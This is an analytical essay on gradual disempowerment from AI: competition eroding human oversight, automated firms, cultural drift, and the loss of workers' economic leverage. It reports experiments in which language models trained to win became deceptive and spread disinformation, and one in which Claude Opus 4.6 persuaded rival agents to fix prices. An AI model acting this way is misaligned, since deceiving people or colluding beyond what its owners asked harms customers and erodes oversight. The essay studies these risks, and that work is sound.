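Butler explicitly describes the competition and much of the network, but his machines don't choose anything. People choose them, and nobody would buy a machine that was no use to any person. In the production web, an automated company chooses its suppliers, and a supplier run by people can lose an order for being slow even if the customers at the end of the chain would have preferred it. This additional causal step changes the forecast. Butler expected machines to look after people because they needed them, but the companies in the web eventually don't need people.

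### Free choices and forced outcomes

Melman objected to talk of forced outcomes because people order the weapons and sign the contracts. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) offers a way to accept this and still say that competition decides the result. Under his theory, military–economic adaptationism, a state or a company can refuse an effective technology, but those that adopt it tend to grow richer or win wars, and the others copy them or lose ground. Someone who studies one company over a few years will see real choices, while someone who studies many countries over centuries may see a pattern that those choices hardly affected. Dafoe argues that both can be right because they are looking at different scales.

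The theory gives little indication of how long firms that keep human oversight can hold out against firms that don't. Suppose the firms with oversight have 90% of a market, and oversight makes them fall behind the other firms by 2% in each round of competition. They start with nine times as much business as the other firms. Their share falls to 10% when they have a ninth as much, so the ratio has to shrink by a factor of 81. At 2% per round, that takes about 220 rounds.

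The decline is hard to notice at first. The firms with oversight lose less than 0.2 percentage points of the market in the first round and still have 77% of it after 50 rounds. Their share falls even if none of them gives up oversight, because business moves to other firms. It would fall faster if struggling firms copied the successful ones.

Lawmakers would have more than two centuries to pass a law during 220 rounds if each round took a year, but only a little over four years if each took a week. Hendrycks is describing this effect when he says that the number of generations matters, not the amount of time, and that AI systems could go through several generations in minutes.

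The comparison isn't quite fair, because an advantage of 2% a week compounds to 180% a year. If oversight costs a firm 2% over the whole year, the decline still takes two centuries, even if the year is divided into 52 rounds of competition. Faster competition shortens the decline only if the firm bears the full cost again in every round.

As AI speeds up the rest of a firm's work, human approval adds proportionally more delay, because people don't read any faster. If a person needs a day to approve a contract, that day adds about 0.3% to a deal that takes a year and about 14% to a deal that takes a week.

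AI can make decisions as well as speed up work. A Victorian mill owner could install faster looms without giving up any decisions. The owner of a modern firm may find that his own decisions are the slowest part of the business, and that competition pushes him to hand them to AI.

The calculation so far leaves out the mistakes that oversight prevents. If firms without oversight have a 4% chance in each round of making an error that destroys half their business, they lose an average of 2% per round, which cancels their advantage. Competition would therefore protect oversight only in industries where errors are frequent and harm the firms that make them.

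### Experiments with competing agents

The production web scenario depends on assumptions about how AI systems will behave when they compete and trade, and researchers have begun to test some of these assumptions in simulations.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had language models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users, and trained them on the responses that won. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, who used "Moloch" to mean whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the election task, models that gained 4.9% in vote share produced 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation increased even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful.

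This result is the best evidence so far for Hendrycks's claim that selection can favour deceit, because the researchers rewarded only winning and the models also became dishonest. But the audiences were language models too, and real customers may notice a false claim or remember it. A seller with no rivals might also learn to lie if it were trained only to increase sales. The result may therefore illustrate Christiano's problem, the pursuit of a measurable stand-in for the real goal, as much as the effects of competition.

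Another experiment, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) by Gagan Bansal, Wenyue Hua and colleagues, bears on the claim that automated firms will prefer fast partners. In a simulated market, some AI agents shopped for consumers and others sold for businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

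This behavior fits the production web well, but its cause is different. Critch's companies prefer fast partners because speed is profitable, whereas these agents took the first offer even when waiting would have served their customers better. It looks more like a flaw in the agents than a response to competition, and a marketplace could largely remove it by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together.

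Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros tested selection more directly in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was catastrophic for them in hostile populations. Anthropic's models returned to cooperating most readily after a betrayal. Models from different companies thus varied in ways that affected their survival, as Hendrycks's conditions require. But the penalty for cooperating depended on who else was playing, so selection did not simply favour the most selfish.

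Unlike Butler's steam engines, AI agents that can choose their strategies can also choose to stop competing. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses, reported on a simulation in which several agents ran rival vending machines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. AI-run firms in a cartel would face less pressure to cut oversight because they would no longer be undercutting one another, but customers would pay more. The cartel would also show that the firms can make agreements their owners never asked for.

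### Restraining the race

One objection is that governments often restrain competition. Many countries' laws stop factories from cutting costs by employing children or dumping waste into rivers. In the earlier calculation, a rule that took 2% of growth per round from firms without oversight would cancel their advantage and stop the decline.

Critch and Russell also call for regulation. They compare algorithms to food containing traces of lead, which a regulator has to test for because no customer can detect it in one meal. They want companies to report their use of computing power much as they report their use of money. They also want an institution to monitor how AI systems interact across the whole economy and to check whether people could still shut them down. Inspecting companies one at a time would not be enough, because in their story no single company has done anything that an inspector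 would notice.

The dispute is therefore about whether such rules would work, and weak rules mostly delay the decline of firms with oversight. Suppose that in one round out of 20, a regulator catches a firm operating without oversight and fines it a fifth of its business. On average the firm loses 1% per round, which is half its advantage. The firms with oversight still fall from 90% to 10% of the market, but this now takes about 450 rounds, or just under nine years at one round a week.

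In one scenario in Critch's 2021 post, some governments loosen their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter governments have to follow or lose influence. Critch acknowledges that competition sometimes raises standards instead, and that industries differ. A large country can also make foreign companies follow its rules if they want to sell there, but only while they need its customers. A closed loop would end that need, so regulation has a much better chance before the loop closes.

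Alexander doubted that governments could regulate automated companies at all. He imagined a ride-sharing app that took payment in Bitcoin and had no owner, so a government could not destroy it without arresting every driver and passenger. The production web would be easier to regulate, at least early on, because it needs mines, factories and power lines that inspectors can find.

The other hope is that only a few companies can build the most capable AI. In Hendrycks's optimistic story, one trustworthy laboratory sells its system so cheaply that others have little incentive to build their own, and the laboratory's good intentions shape nearly all advanced AI. Hendrycks thinks this highly improbable. Even without a monopoly, though, selection would have less variation to work on if a handful of developers supplied the models behind most agents and all built in the same limits. He would presumably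 answer that customers will still adapt these models, and that less scrupulous customers will loosen whatever limits they can.

How long a few leading AI companies could keep limits on their models depends on how far ahead they are. If the limits make their models 2% less useful and the best unrestricted competitor is 10% less useful than their models would be without limits, most users will accept the limits. Once that gap shrinks to 1%, users have a reason to switch. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented coordination between countries and companies could prevent the competition he fears. Such coordination would also leave a few companies and governments deciding what everyone else's AI may do, which is closer to the power concentration that economists worry about than to a world nobody controls.

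## The 2025 paper: institutions that no longer need people

Any plan to restrain competition between AI systems relies on institutions that still act for people. A government has to want to regulate automated companies, for example, and voters have to want it to. Kulveit and colleagues ask why such institutions serve people in the first place, and whether they would go on doing so once machines did most of the work. They set out their argument in six claims:

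1. Large systems such as governments and markets respond to what people do, and in turn shape people's future. These systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep the systems aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human work and thought.
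3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift far enough together, people will lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

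The claim about bad rewards applies Christiano's argument about proxies to whole institutions. "Gradual Disempowerment" mainly adds the idea that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. If so, people who left all the work to machines could lose control of institutions even if they kept their votes and purchases.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

The deliberate steering is explicit alignment. Implicit alignment is the pressure on institutions to serve people that comes from needing their work and cooperation.

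Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the implicit kind with coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they do useful work themselves. Coffee drinkers can get their coffee without anyone in the chain caring about them. States depend on people too. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can question or refuse orders.

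Many deliberate controls on institutions also work only because institutions need people. A boycott hurts a company that needs customers, and a court order takes effect only if officials carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect AI to weaken voting and consumer choice as well.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that implicit alignment may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because they have never been without it. This is plausible, but the lack of cases without implicit alignment also makes its strength hard to measure. Public schools, for example, exist partly because voters want them and partly because states needed educated workers to compete economically. If machines removed that need, voters would still want schools, but how many stayed open would depend on how much each cause had contributed. That is hard to know because the two have nearly always operated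 together.

### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each system. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their share of influence. The economy grows quickly and people may live comfortably on investments or public payments, but more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. Crime falls and public services improve, but citizens and even politicians can no longer follow or change what the government does.

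"Gradual Disempowerment" compares people's future position in culture with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach a wider public, and have strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures have little influence within the states that surround them. Human culture could likewise flourish at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce.

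In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. A smaller share of income need not cause this. If people's share of all income fell from 60% to 1% while the economy grew a hundredfold, their income would still rise by two thirds. But the amount of land would stay the same, so if people and AI-run companies spent the same fraction of their incomes on land, people's share of it would also fall from 60% to 1%. A falling share of income therefore most threatens people's access to goods that growth can't multiply, and Kulveit and colleagues name land, energy and raw materials. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment stayed cheap.

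The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, in a passage Joy quoted in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Kulveit and colleagues also compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand. The comparison fits their extreme case poorly, because cattle are fed, and is closer to Butler's forecast that machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs.

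### Ideas that can outlive the people they ruin

The argument about culture differs most from the older warnings, and it doesn't depend on anyone losing a job. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Following the evolutionary theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, they treat these as variants that compete to spread. Some variants, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or forcing people to take part.

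Helpful and ruinous ideas have always needed living people to hold them and pass them on. Helpful ideas spread partly because the communities that held them did well. Ruinous ideas could spread too, but communities that adopted them tended to fail in competition with others, and the ideas disappeared with them.

Suppose each member of a sect wins two converts a year. If the sect's teachings leave members able to preach for ten years, each wins 20 converts and the sect grows. If the teachings ruin members within three months, each wins half a convert on average and the sect dies out. If chatbots do the preaching instead, the teachings can ruin every convert within three months and still spread, because the chatbots are unharmed.

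A printed book can also outlast the people who believe it, but it still needs human readers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could eventually become the audience as well.

The old limit on harmful beliefs worked by letting the communities that held them fail, so it did little for their members. It protected everyone else only if other communities with healthier beliefs could take over. Kulveit and colleagues call it an imperfect guardrail. They also cite Robin Hanson, who argues that the feedback favouring beliefs good for human welfare has weakened, and that the resulting "cultural drift" could end in catastrophe, though not necessarily extinction. If he is right, AI would be removing a protection that was already failing.

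Greater speed is one further change that would make harmful ideas more common as well as longer-lived. People have learned slowly and painfully to cope with spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. AI systems could test new ways of holding people's attention much faster than people learn to resist them, even if the systems were only trying to please.

The other change is in which ideas spread. Once AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what circulates, ideas that are easy for them to reproduce gain an advantage. The paper's example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1, another company's model, behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

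Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The case is mixed evidence for their argument. Machines could easily reproduce the character, but it became famous because people found it worth talking about. Developers then adjusted their products to keep it from reappearing. Deliberate human control worked in this case, although the character was conspicuous and no company wanted it.

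The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts the central point. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes that cultural evolution used to stay within limits that kept people productive and therefore alive, and that these limits will no longer apply once AI makes human labour obsolete. He agrees that an ideology favouring human extinction could then flourish more easily, because human deaths would no longer stop the work that sustains it.

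He replies that Kulveit and colleagues have looked mainly at the supply of culture. AI systems may produce most of it, but people who own most of the wealth would still decide what sells, and people have strong instincts against dying. They would also prefer to deal with AI systems that are good for them, which would discourage harmful ideas, even those that circulated only among machines. People exploited by addictive content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

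This is a good reply to the claim that nothing would replace the old limit, but it depends on three conditions. The first is that people keep their wealth. Davidson states this condition himself and concedes that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people lost both their economic position and their legal protections.

Second, the consumers who matter must include most people. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own much capital once wages disappear. These owners' tastes would protect them from content they disliked, but would do much less for people with no money to spend.

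Third, what people want must remain a reasonable guide to what is good for them. Copying successful neighbours protects people from a harmful habit only when some neighbours have avoided it and the damage shows quickly.

Later in his notes, Davidson builds a stronger version of the paper's case in which this last condition fails. People profit from AI systems that pursue worthless projects of their own, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They stop caring about what happens in 20 years and prefer AI assistants that play down the danger. A shrinking minority still wants the truth, but the others treat its warnings as attacks on their status. In this story wealthy consumers do shape culture, but badly. Davidson assumes the AI systems are not fully aligned, and he finds the story more convincing than he expected.

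### How trouble spreads between systems

Davidson's reply depends on the economy protecting culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another for any purpose, so they won't necessarily keep one another in check. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking.

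Redistribution is Kulveit and colleagues' main example of a remedy that backfires. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the state taxes the profits and sends everyone a monthly payment. People can buy food again, but they now rely on the state for income, and the state no longer relies on them for taxes. They write that the state "would now have gained economic leverage over humans". People's livelihoods then depend on the state continuing to act in their interest, while it has its own reasons to automate and rely on them less.

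*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the term "shifting the burden" for cases where limiting the harm from one part of society, such as culture or government, increases the influence of another. If governments restrict harmful AI-made content, people gain some protection, but officials gain power over what anyone may say. If citizens get more direct power over the government to prevent abuses, its decisions become more exposed to the influence of AI-made culture on what citizens believe.

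The redistribution example shows that the payments would be insecure, but not that they would stop. Pensioners in many democracies already live on public money, and politicians court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have never had to rely on votes alone, because they live among a working population that the state still needs.

Mutual reinforcement doesn't necessarily produce a collapse either. Suppose AI directly reduces people's economic influence by 10 points. Each point they lose in the economy lowers their political influence by half a point, and each point they lose in politics lowers their economic influence by half a point. The losses soon settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each lost point took away nine-tenths of a point instead of half, the totals would be about 53 and 47. The losses would continue until people had no influence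 left only if each lost point took away a full point or more elsewhere.

The paper doesn't estimate how strong these links are. Its argument doesn't rely on them entirely, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies, governments and individuals to have separate reasons for replacing people with AI. But without some idea of how strong the links are, "mutually reinforcing" could describe a moderate setback as well as a permanent loss.

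These links can also help people, as in Davidson's example of wealthy consumers. Kulveit and colleagues mention that a cultural stigma against an industry can cripple its ability to recruit. Such stigma restrains harmful companies today, but automation could remove that check, since a company that employs only machines doesn't need to recruit people.

### Ellul's technique

Seventy-one years before this paper, Ellul described a society of interlocking systems that nobody directs. His "technique", the sum of efficient methods in every field, includes accounting, advertising and police work as well as machines.

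According to Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, Ellul thought that techniques in older societies were local and limited in use, so people could fit them into a way of life they had chosen for other reasons. In modern societies, he thought, technique has spread to every place and activity, and people now fit their lives around it.

According to Ellul, technique is self-augmenting because each advance creates problems that only another advance can solve. More productive machines required new commercial methods to keep them busy. Their goods required people to move to cities, which in turn needed urban planning and mass amusements to make life there tolerable. People carried out every step, but mostly in response to the step before. An essay on Ellul in The New Atlantis describes technique as operating independently of human activity, "although not without"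 it.

Ellul also argued that people cannot keep the good parts of technique and discard the rest. For example, he held that research on nuclear energy had to pass through the atomic bomb, because the bomb's technical problems came first. Heystee concludes that people cannot switch technique off like a machine, because it includes their own training and habits, and most of them contribute to it willingly.

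Much of this resembles the 2025 argument. In both, nobody has to plan the outcome, and a solution in one part of society creates a problem in another. Ellul could well have used redistribution that leaves people dependent on the state as an example.

The two accounts differ about causes. Heystee, applying Ellul, says that image recognition and language software came from the need to process the data that earlier techniques had produced, not from financial incentives. This is hard to believe, because the industry spends so heavily in the hope of profit. At a 1962 conference, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, found Ellul's concept too broad, and the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong said Ellul had turned technology into a Frankenstein's monster. Heystee himself rewrites many of Ellul's sentences so that people perform the actions. Kulveit and colleagues name the incentives of companies,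 states and individuals, which makes their account easier to check and suggests where someone might intervene.

Kulveit and colleagues differ from Ellul even more about whether the system needs people. Ellul wrote that technique steadily reduces the human part in a task, from factory work to flying aeroplanes, and adapts the people it can't remove to the machine. But in a passage on the police that Heystee quotes, he says that an economy requiring ever more production can't accept "nonproducers", so the police must find ways to put "these useless consumers to work". Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that has no use for most people and may eventually stop supplying what they need.

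### Kaczynski's drift into dependence

The argument by Kaczynski that Joy quoted assumes that machines can do everything better than people can. It then considers two cases, one in which the machines make all their own decisions and one in which people keep control of them. Kaczynski explains how the first could happen without people choosing to give up power or the machines choosing to seize it.

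As society becomes more complex and machines more intelligent, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make. At that point the machines are in effective control, and people depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but saw some merit in this reasoning. Kaczynski's argument is the closest older statement of the whole gradual scenario and contains most of what people now associate with it: the change is slow, each step is sensible, and nobody can reverse the result. Clarke's 2020 discussion of dependency adds examples but little to the logic.

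Kaczynski gives no reason to think that life under the machines would go badly. In his account, people hand over decisions because the results are better, and he doesn't say why the results should get worse. He says we "can't make any conjectures as to the results", because nobody can guess how such machines might behave. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect that as institutions stop needing people, they will serve them less well, whatever the individual machines are like.

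Kaczynski does raise the idea that people might no longer be needed, but in his second case, where a small elite keeps control of the machines and the rest of humanity becomes "superfluous" because its work has lost its value. He asks what such an elite might do with everyone else, but he doesn't use the idea to explain why institutions that nobody controls would neglect people.

Ellul and Kaczynski explain why people can't leave the system, while Kulveit and colleagues explain why it used to serve people and why it might stop. These problems would also be distinct in a town with a single water company. The townspeople can't do without the company, but whether their water stays clean depends on what the company gains by keeping it clean. A decline in quality would do little lasting harm if they could easily get water elsewhere, and depending on the company would be tolerable if it always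 had good reason to keep the water clean.

The paper therefore adds a causal step that neither older writer states, but it doesn't make their arguments obsolete. A loss of implicit alignment would be permanent only if people couldn't go back to running things themselves, and the argument that they couldn't is largely Kaczynski's.

### Have institutions been "fairly aligned"?

The additional step assumes that institutions now give people more or less what they want. Ellul denied this. He thought that modern society pursues efficiency, and that human purposes survive only where they don't conflict with efficiency. Heystee uses this to argue that technology is already out of control, and he criticises Nick Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, for warning that AI might get out of control some day.

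He makes three criticisms, and they apply unevenly to the 2025 paper. His complaint that AI critics fear one identifiable machine misses it, since Kulveit and colleagues describe no such machine. But they do assume that people can still change course and that the loss of control lies in the future, and he rejects both assumptions. (Ellul was less absolute than this suggests. By Heystee's account, he allowed that enough individual resistance could change a society's direction in ways nobody can foresee.)

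Rising incomes and longer lives seem to count against Ellul. He would answer that technique also shapes what people want, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that it serves them. This makes his position hard to refute, because he could count both contentment and misery as evidence for it. But his answer also exposes a weakness in the paper's definition of alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. By that definition, a society that trained its members to want whatever it produced would be perfectly aligned.

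Kulveit and colleagues admit in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. They say it is still possible to judge how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but welfare is a different standard from getting what one wants, and the paper uses both. In the January 2025 abstract, they say that reliance on people tends to align institutions with human "interests". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) changed the word to "preferences" in *Position*, the version that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

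Whether alignment means satisfying people's preferences or serving their interests matters most if the change is gradual. When Joy took his worries about robots to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Getting used to them is close to a solution if alignment means satisfying preferences, but it is part of the danger if alignment means serving people's interests.

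Kulveit and colleagues give many historical counterexamples to their own premise. Governments have seized property and revoked rights, and ideologies have driven people to murder, suicide and genocide. Markets have supported trades that most people now find repugnant, and human trafficking is still widespread. The paper also cites D. Leggett's argument that where regulation is weak, companies can have a legal duty to harm human welfare if doing so benefits their shareholders.

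All of these institutions depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this dependence gave people some influence, and that systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. This defence is weaker than the phrase "fairly aligned" suggests. Slave owners depended completely on human labour, which gave them a reason to keep workers alive and obedient but no reason to free them. A state that needs a large population can still destroy a minority within it.

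The counterexamples are still consistent with a weaker premise, that institutions' dependence on people limits how badly they can treat a population as a whole. Ellul could probably have accepted this, since a society that forces everyone to work has to keep its workers fed. Even this weaker premise makes the loss of dependence dangerous, because AI could remove the limit by replacing the people institutions rely on.

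If institutions' dependence on people guarantees only survival, the loss of that dependence is not enough to predict a general decline from present conditions. Rights, leisure and a say in government must then owe a good deal to other causes, such as political campaigns and moral beliefs, and AI might leave some of these in place. Kulveit and colleagues think dependence explains much more, because states extended schooling and political rights largely to get skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers, and the evidence for that is in the history of how people won those concessions.

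## The loss of human economic leverage

The history of those concessions only partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Britain gave nearly all men and many women the vote in 1918, after relying on them for four years to fight and make munitions. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, when no war or labour shortage forced it to. After the Black Death, English labourers won higher wages despite a law against wage increases. In much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords tied peasants to the land over the following centuries. Workers who are hard to replace have more bargaining power, but their employers and rulers also have more reason to coerce them.

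Economic leverage is the power to extract concessions by withholding work, taxes, spending or military service. According to the leverage argument, full automation would take away all these forms of leverage, and people's incomes and rights would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

### What people can withhold

The power of a strike depends on how well others can manage without the strikers. In early 1974 a dispute with coal miners left Britain so short of fuel that the government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost it, and the next government settled with the miners. In 1984 the miners' union struck again, for almost a year, and lost. The country could manage without the strikers for longer this time because the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations, generators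 burned more oil, and thousands of miners kept working. An employer whose machines can do every job could manage without strikers indefinitely.

Workers also use this power without striking whenever they can credibly leave for another job. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and economic incentives, Drago and Laine (2025) mention the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley companies offered programmers. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power.

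A government that depends on taxes from wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. It also needs their cooperation, because millions of people can hide income or earn less. If it raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies instead, it would need much less from the public. It would have to keep those companies content, though, so they would gain some of the leverage the public lost.

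One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well still prefer human teachers, but that the state may no longer fund the schools. People without wages can't pay a teacher themselves either, and they can't boycott a company whose products they can't afford.

Military service matters because it limits what a government can do by force. Drago and Laine draw on MacInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which discusses how new weapons changed ancient societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm large infantry armies, and wealth and power became less concentrated. Cheap autonomous drones could reverse this. They would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse their orders, as some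 Soviet units did during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991.

People may lose leverage before machines can do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. A student who expects machines to take over translation will not spend five years learning Japanese to become a translator, so the loss of skills that Clarke described could begin before machines can replace them.

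AI's effect on workers' leverage depends on what kind of AI companies build. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson distinguished AI that imitates people from AI that helps them do new things. He wrote that workers lose economic and political bargaining power when machines substitute for them, but can still insist on a share of the gains when machines add to what they can do. He thought engineers, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to choose substitution.

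### What a strike would cost

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, workers receive 60 as wages, and the state taxes all income at 30%. The state collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. If the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, falls to 10% while output and the tax rate stay the same, only 3 of the 30 units come from wages.

These figures understate how much leverage workers lose, because a strike today also idles capital. The factories, lorries and offices that earn the other 40 units cannot run without staff, so the state would lose almost all of its 30 units if everyone stopped work, but only 3 if the machines could run by themselves.

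Smaller strikes would also reduce output less if machines could work without people. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard textbook account of how labour and capital combine, output falls by about 34% if half the workers stop and the labour share is 60%. In an economy where machines work independently and people contribute a tenth of output, the same strike reduces output by 5%.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled how an economy could move from one situation to the other. He assumed that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as is likely true of energy production, and supplementary if it can, as may be true of live performance. Restrepo showed that machines must eventually take on all the bottleneck work, alone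 or alongside people, because a fixed number of workers would otherwise hold back growth.

In the simplest case, in which all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Before full automation, people and computers make each other more productive, and neither can do much alone. Afterwards, their contributions simply add up, and a worker earns the value of the computing power that he or she saves.

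For example, if A is 1, H is 60 and Q is 40, output is 100 and workers receive 60. If Q grows to 540, output rises to 600 and workers still receive 60, which is now a tenth of the total. If Q reaches 5,940, their share falls to 1%, even though their pay has never fallen. When output is 600, a 30% tax raises 180 units. Wages still supply 18 of them, but the state could now lose those 18 without a crisis.

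Restrepo also proved that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. He reasoned that some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If this were worth more than their work in the AI economy, they would already be doing it in a competitive market.

The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents taken together would rise even if it did not. This is less comforting to workers who own no land. Some would also lose a great deal on the way, because their pay could drop suddenly when machines learned the last task that only they could do. (Restrepo discloses that he has sat on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May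 2025.)

He ends by saying that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed". He treats this as a loss of purpose, but it is also a loss of bargaining power. However, his model doesn't include a government, so it can't be used to predict how one would respond.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that once people cannot earn anything, they can improve their position only through activism, by demanding a larger share of what the machines produce. Wiblin pointed out that people without jobs would have more time than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would crack down. He said protest is tolerable today because most people have to go to work and can't block roads all day, and that governments let people move about freely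 partly because the economy needs them to.

This is plausible, but a rich government can also buy off its critics. Saudi Arabia did so in 2011 in response to the Arab uprisings, promising its citizens about $130 billion in new spending.

### Evidence from oil states

Political scientists have long studied governments that do not need their citizens' money. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", a state funded largely by foreign payments for a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of many resource-rich countries to have worse government and more poverty than their wealth would suggest. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its industry, offices and army, and because oil eventually runs out.

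In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to show that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found tentative support for three explanations: oil revenue let governments keep taxes low and spending high, which reduced the demand for a say in government; it paid for larger security forces; and it brought in money without moving people into the industrial and service jobs that have helped citizens elsewhere to organise.

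Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other states in ways unrelated to oil. They therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting before the country produced any oil. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on resources, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

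In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis and argued that it had combined two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments took control of the industry, oil did make a move to democracy less likely. If they are right, oil harms democracy mainly when the money goes straight to the government. An AI boom might then do little harm to democracy while private companies kept most of the profits, but more harm once the state relied on taxing them.

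Less democracy does not always mean worse lives. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Autocrats had ruled both countries since the 1970s, when they were desperately poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. The proposal *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

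Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising spent money on the public, while those who felt safe kept it. So people can have leverage over a government by being dangerous to it, even if they aren't useful to it. Drago and Laine accept this for oil states but don't expect it to last under AI, because better surveillance and autonomous weapons would make uprisings easier to detect and defeat. We can't test their prediction on oil states, which all still rely on human soldiers and police.

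The Gulf monarchies also complicate the idea that states look after the people they need. In several of these countries, migrants do most of the work but have few rights, while citizens, whose work matters less to the economy, receive the subsidies and public jobs. Citizenship and family ties to the ruling group evidently matter a great deal. This may reassure people who expect their government to regard them as its own, but it offers less reassurance about how such a government would treat everyone else.

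Norway is the standard example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter quotes the political scientist Terry Karl making a similar point, that economies and institutions shape each other.

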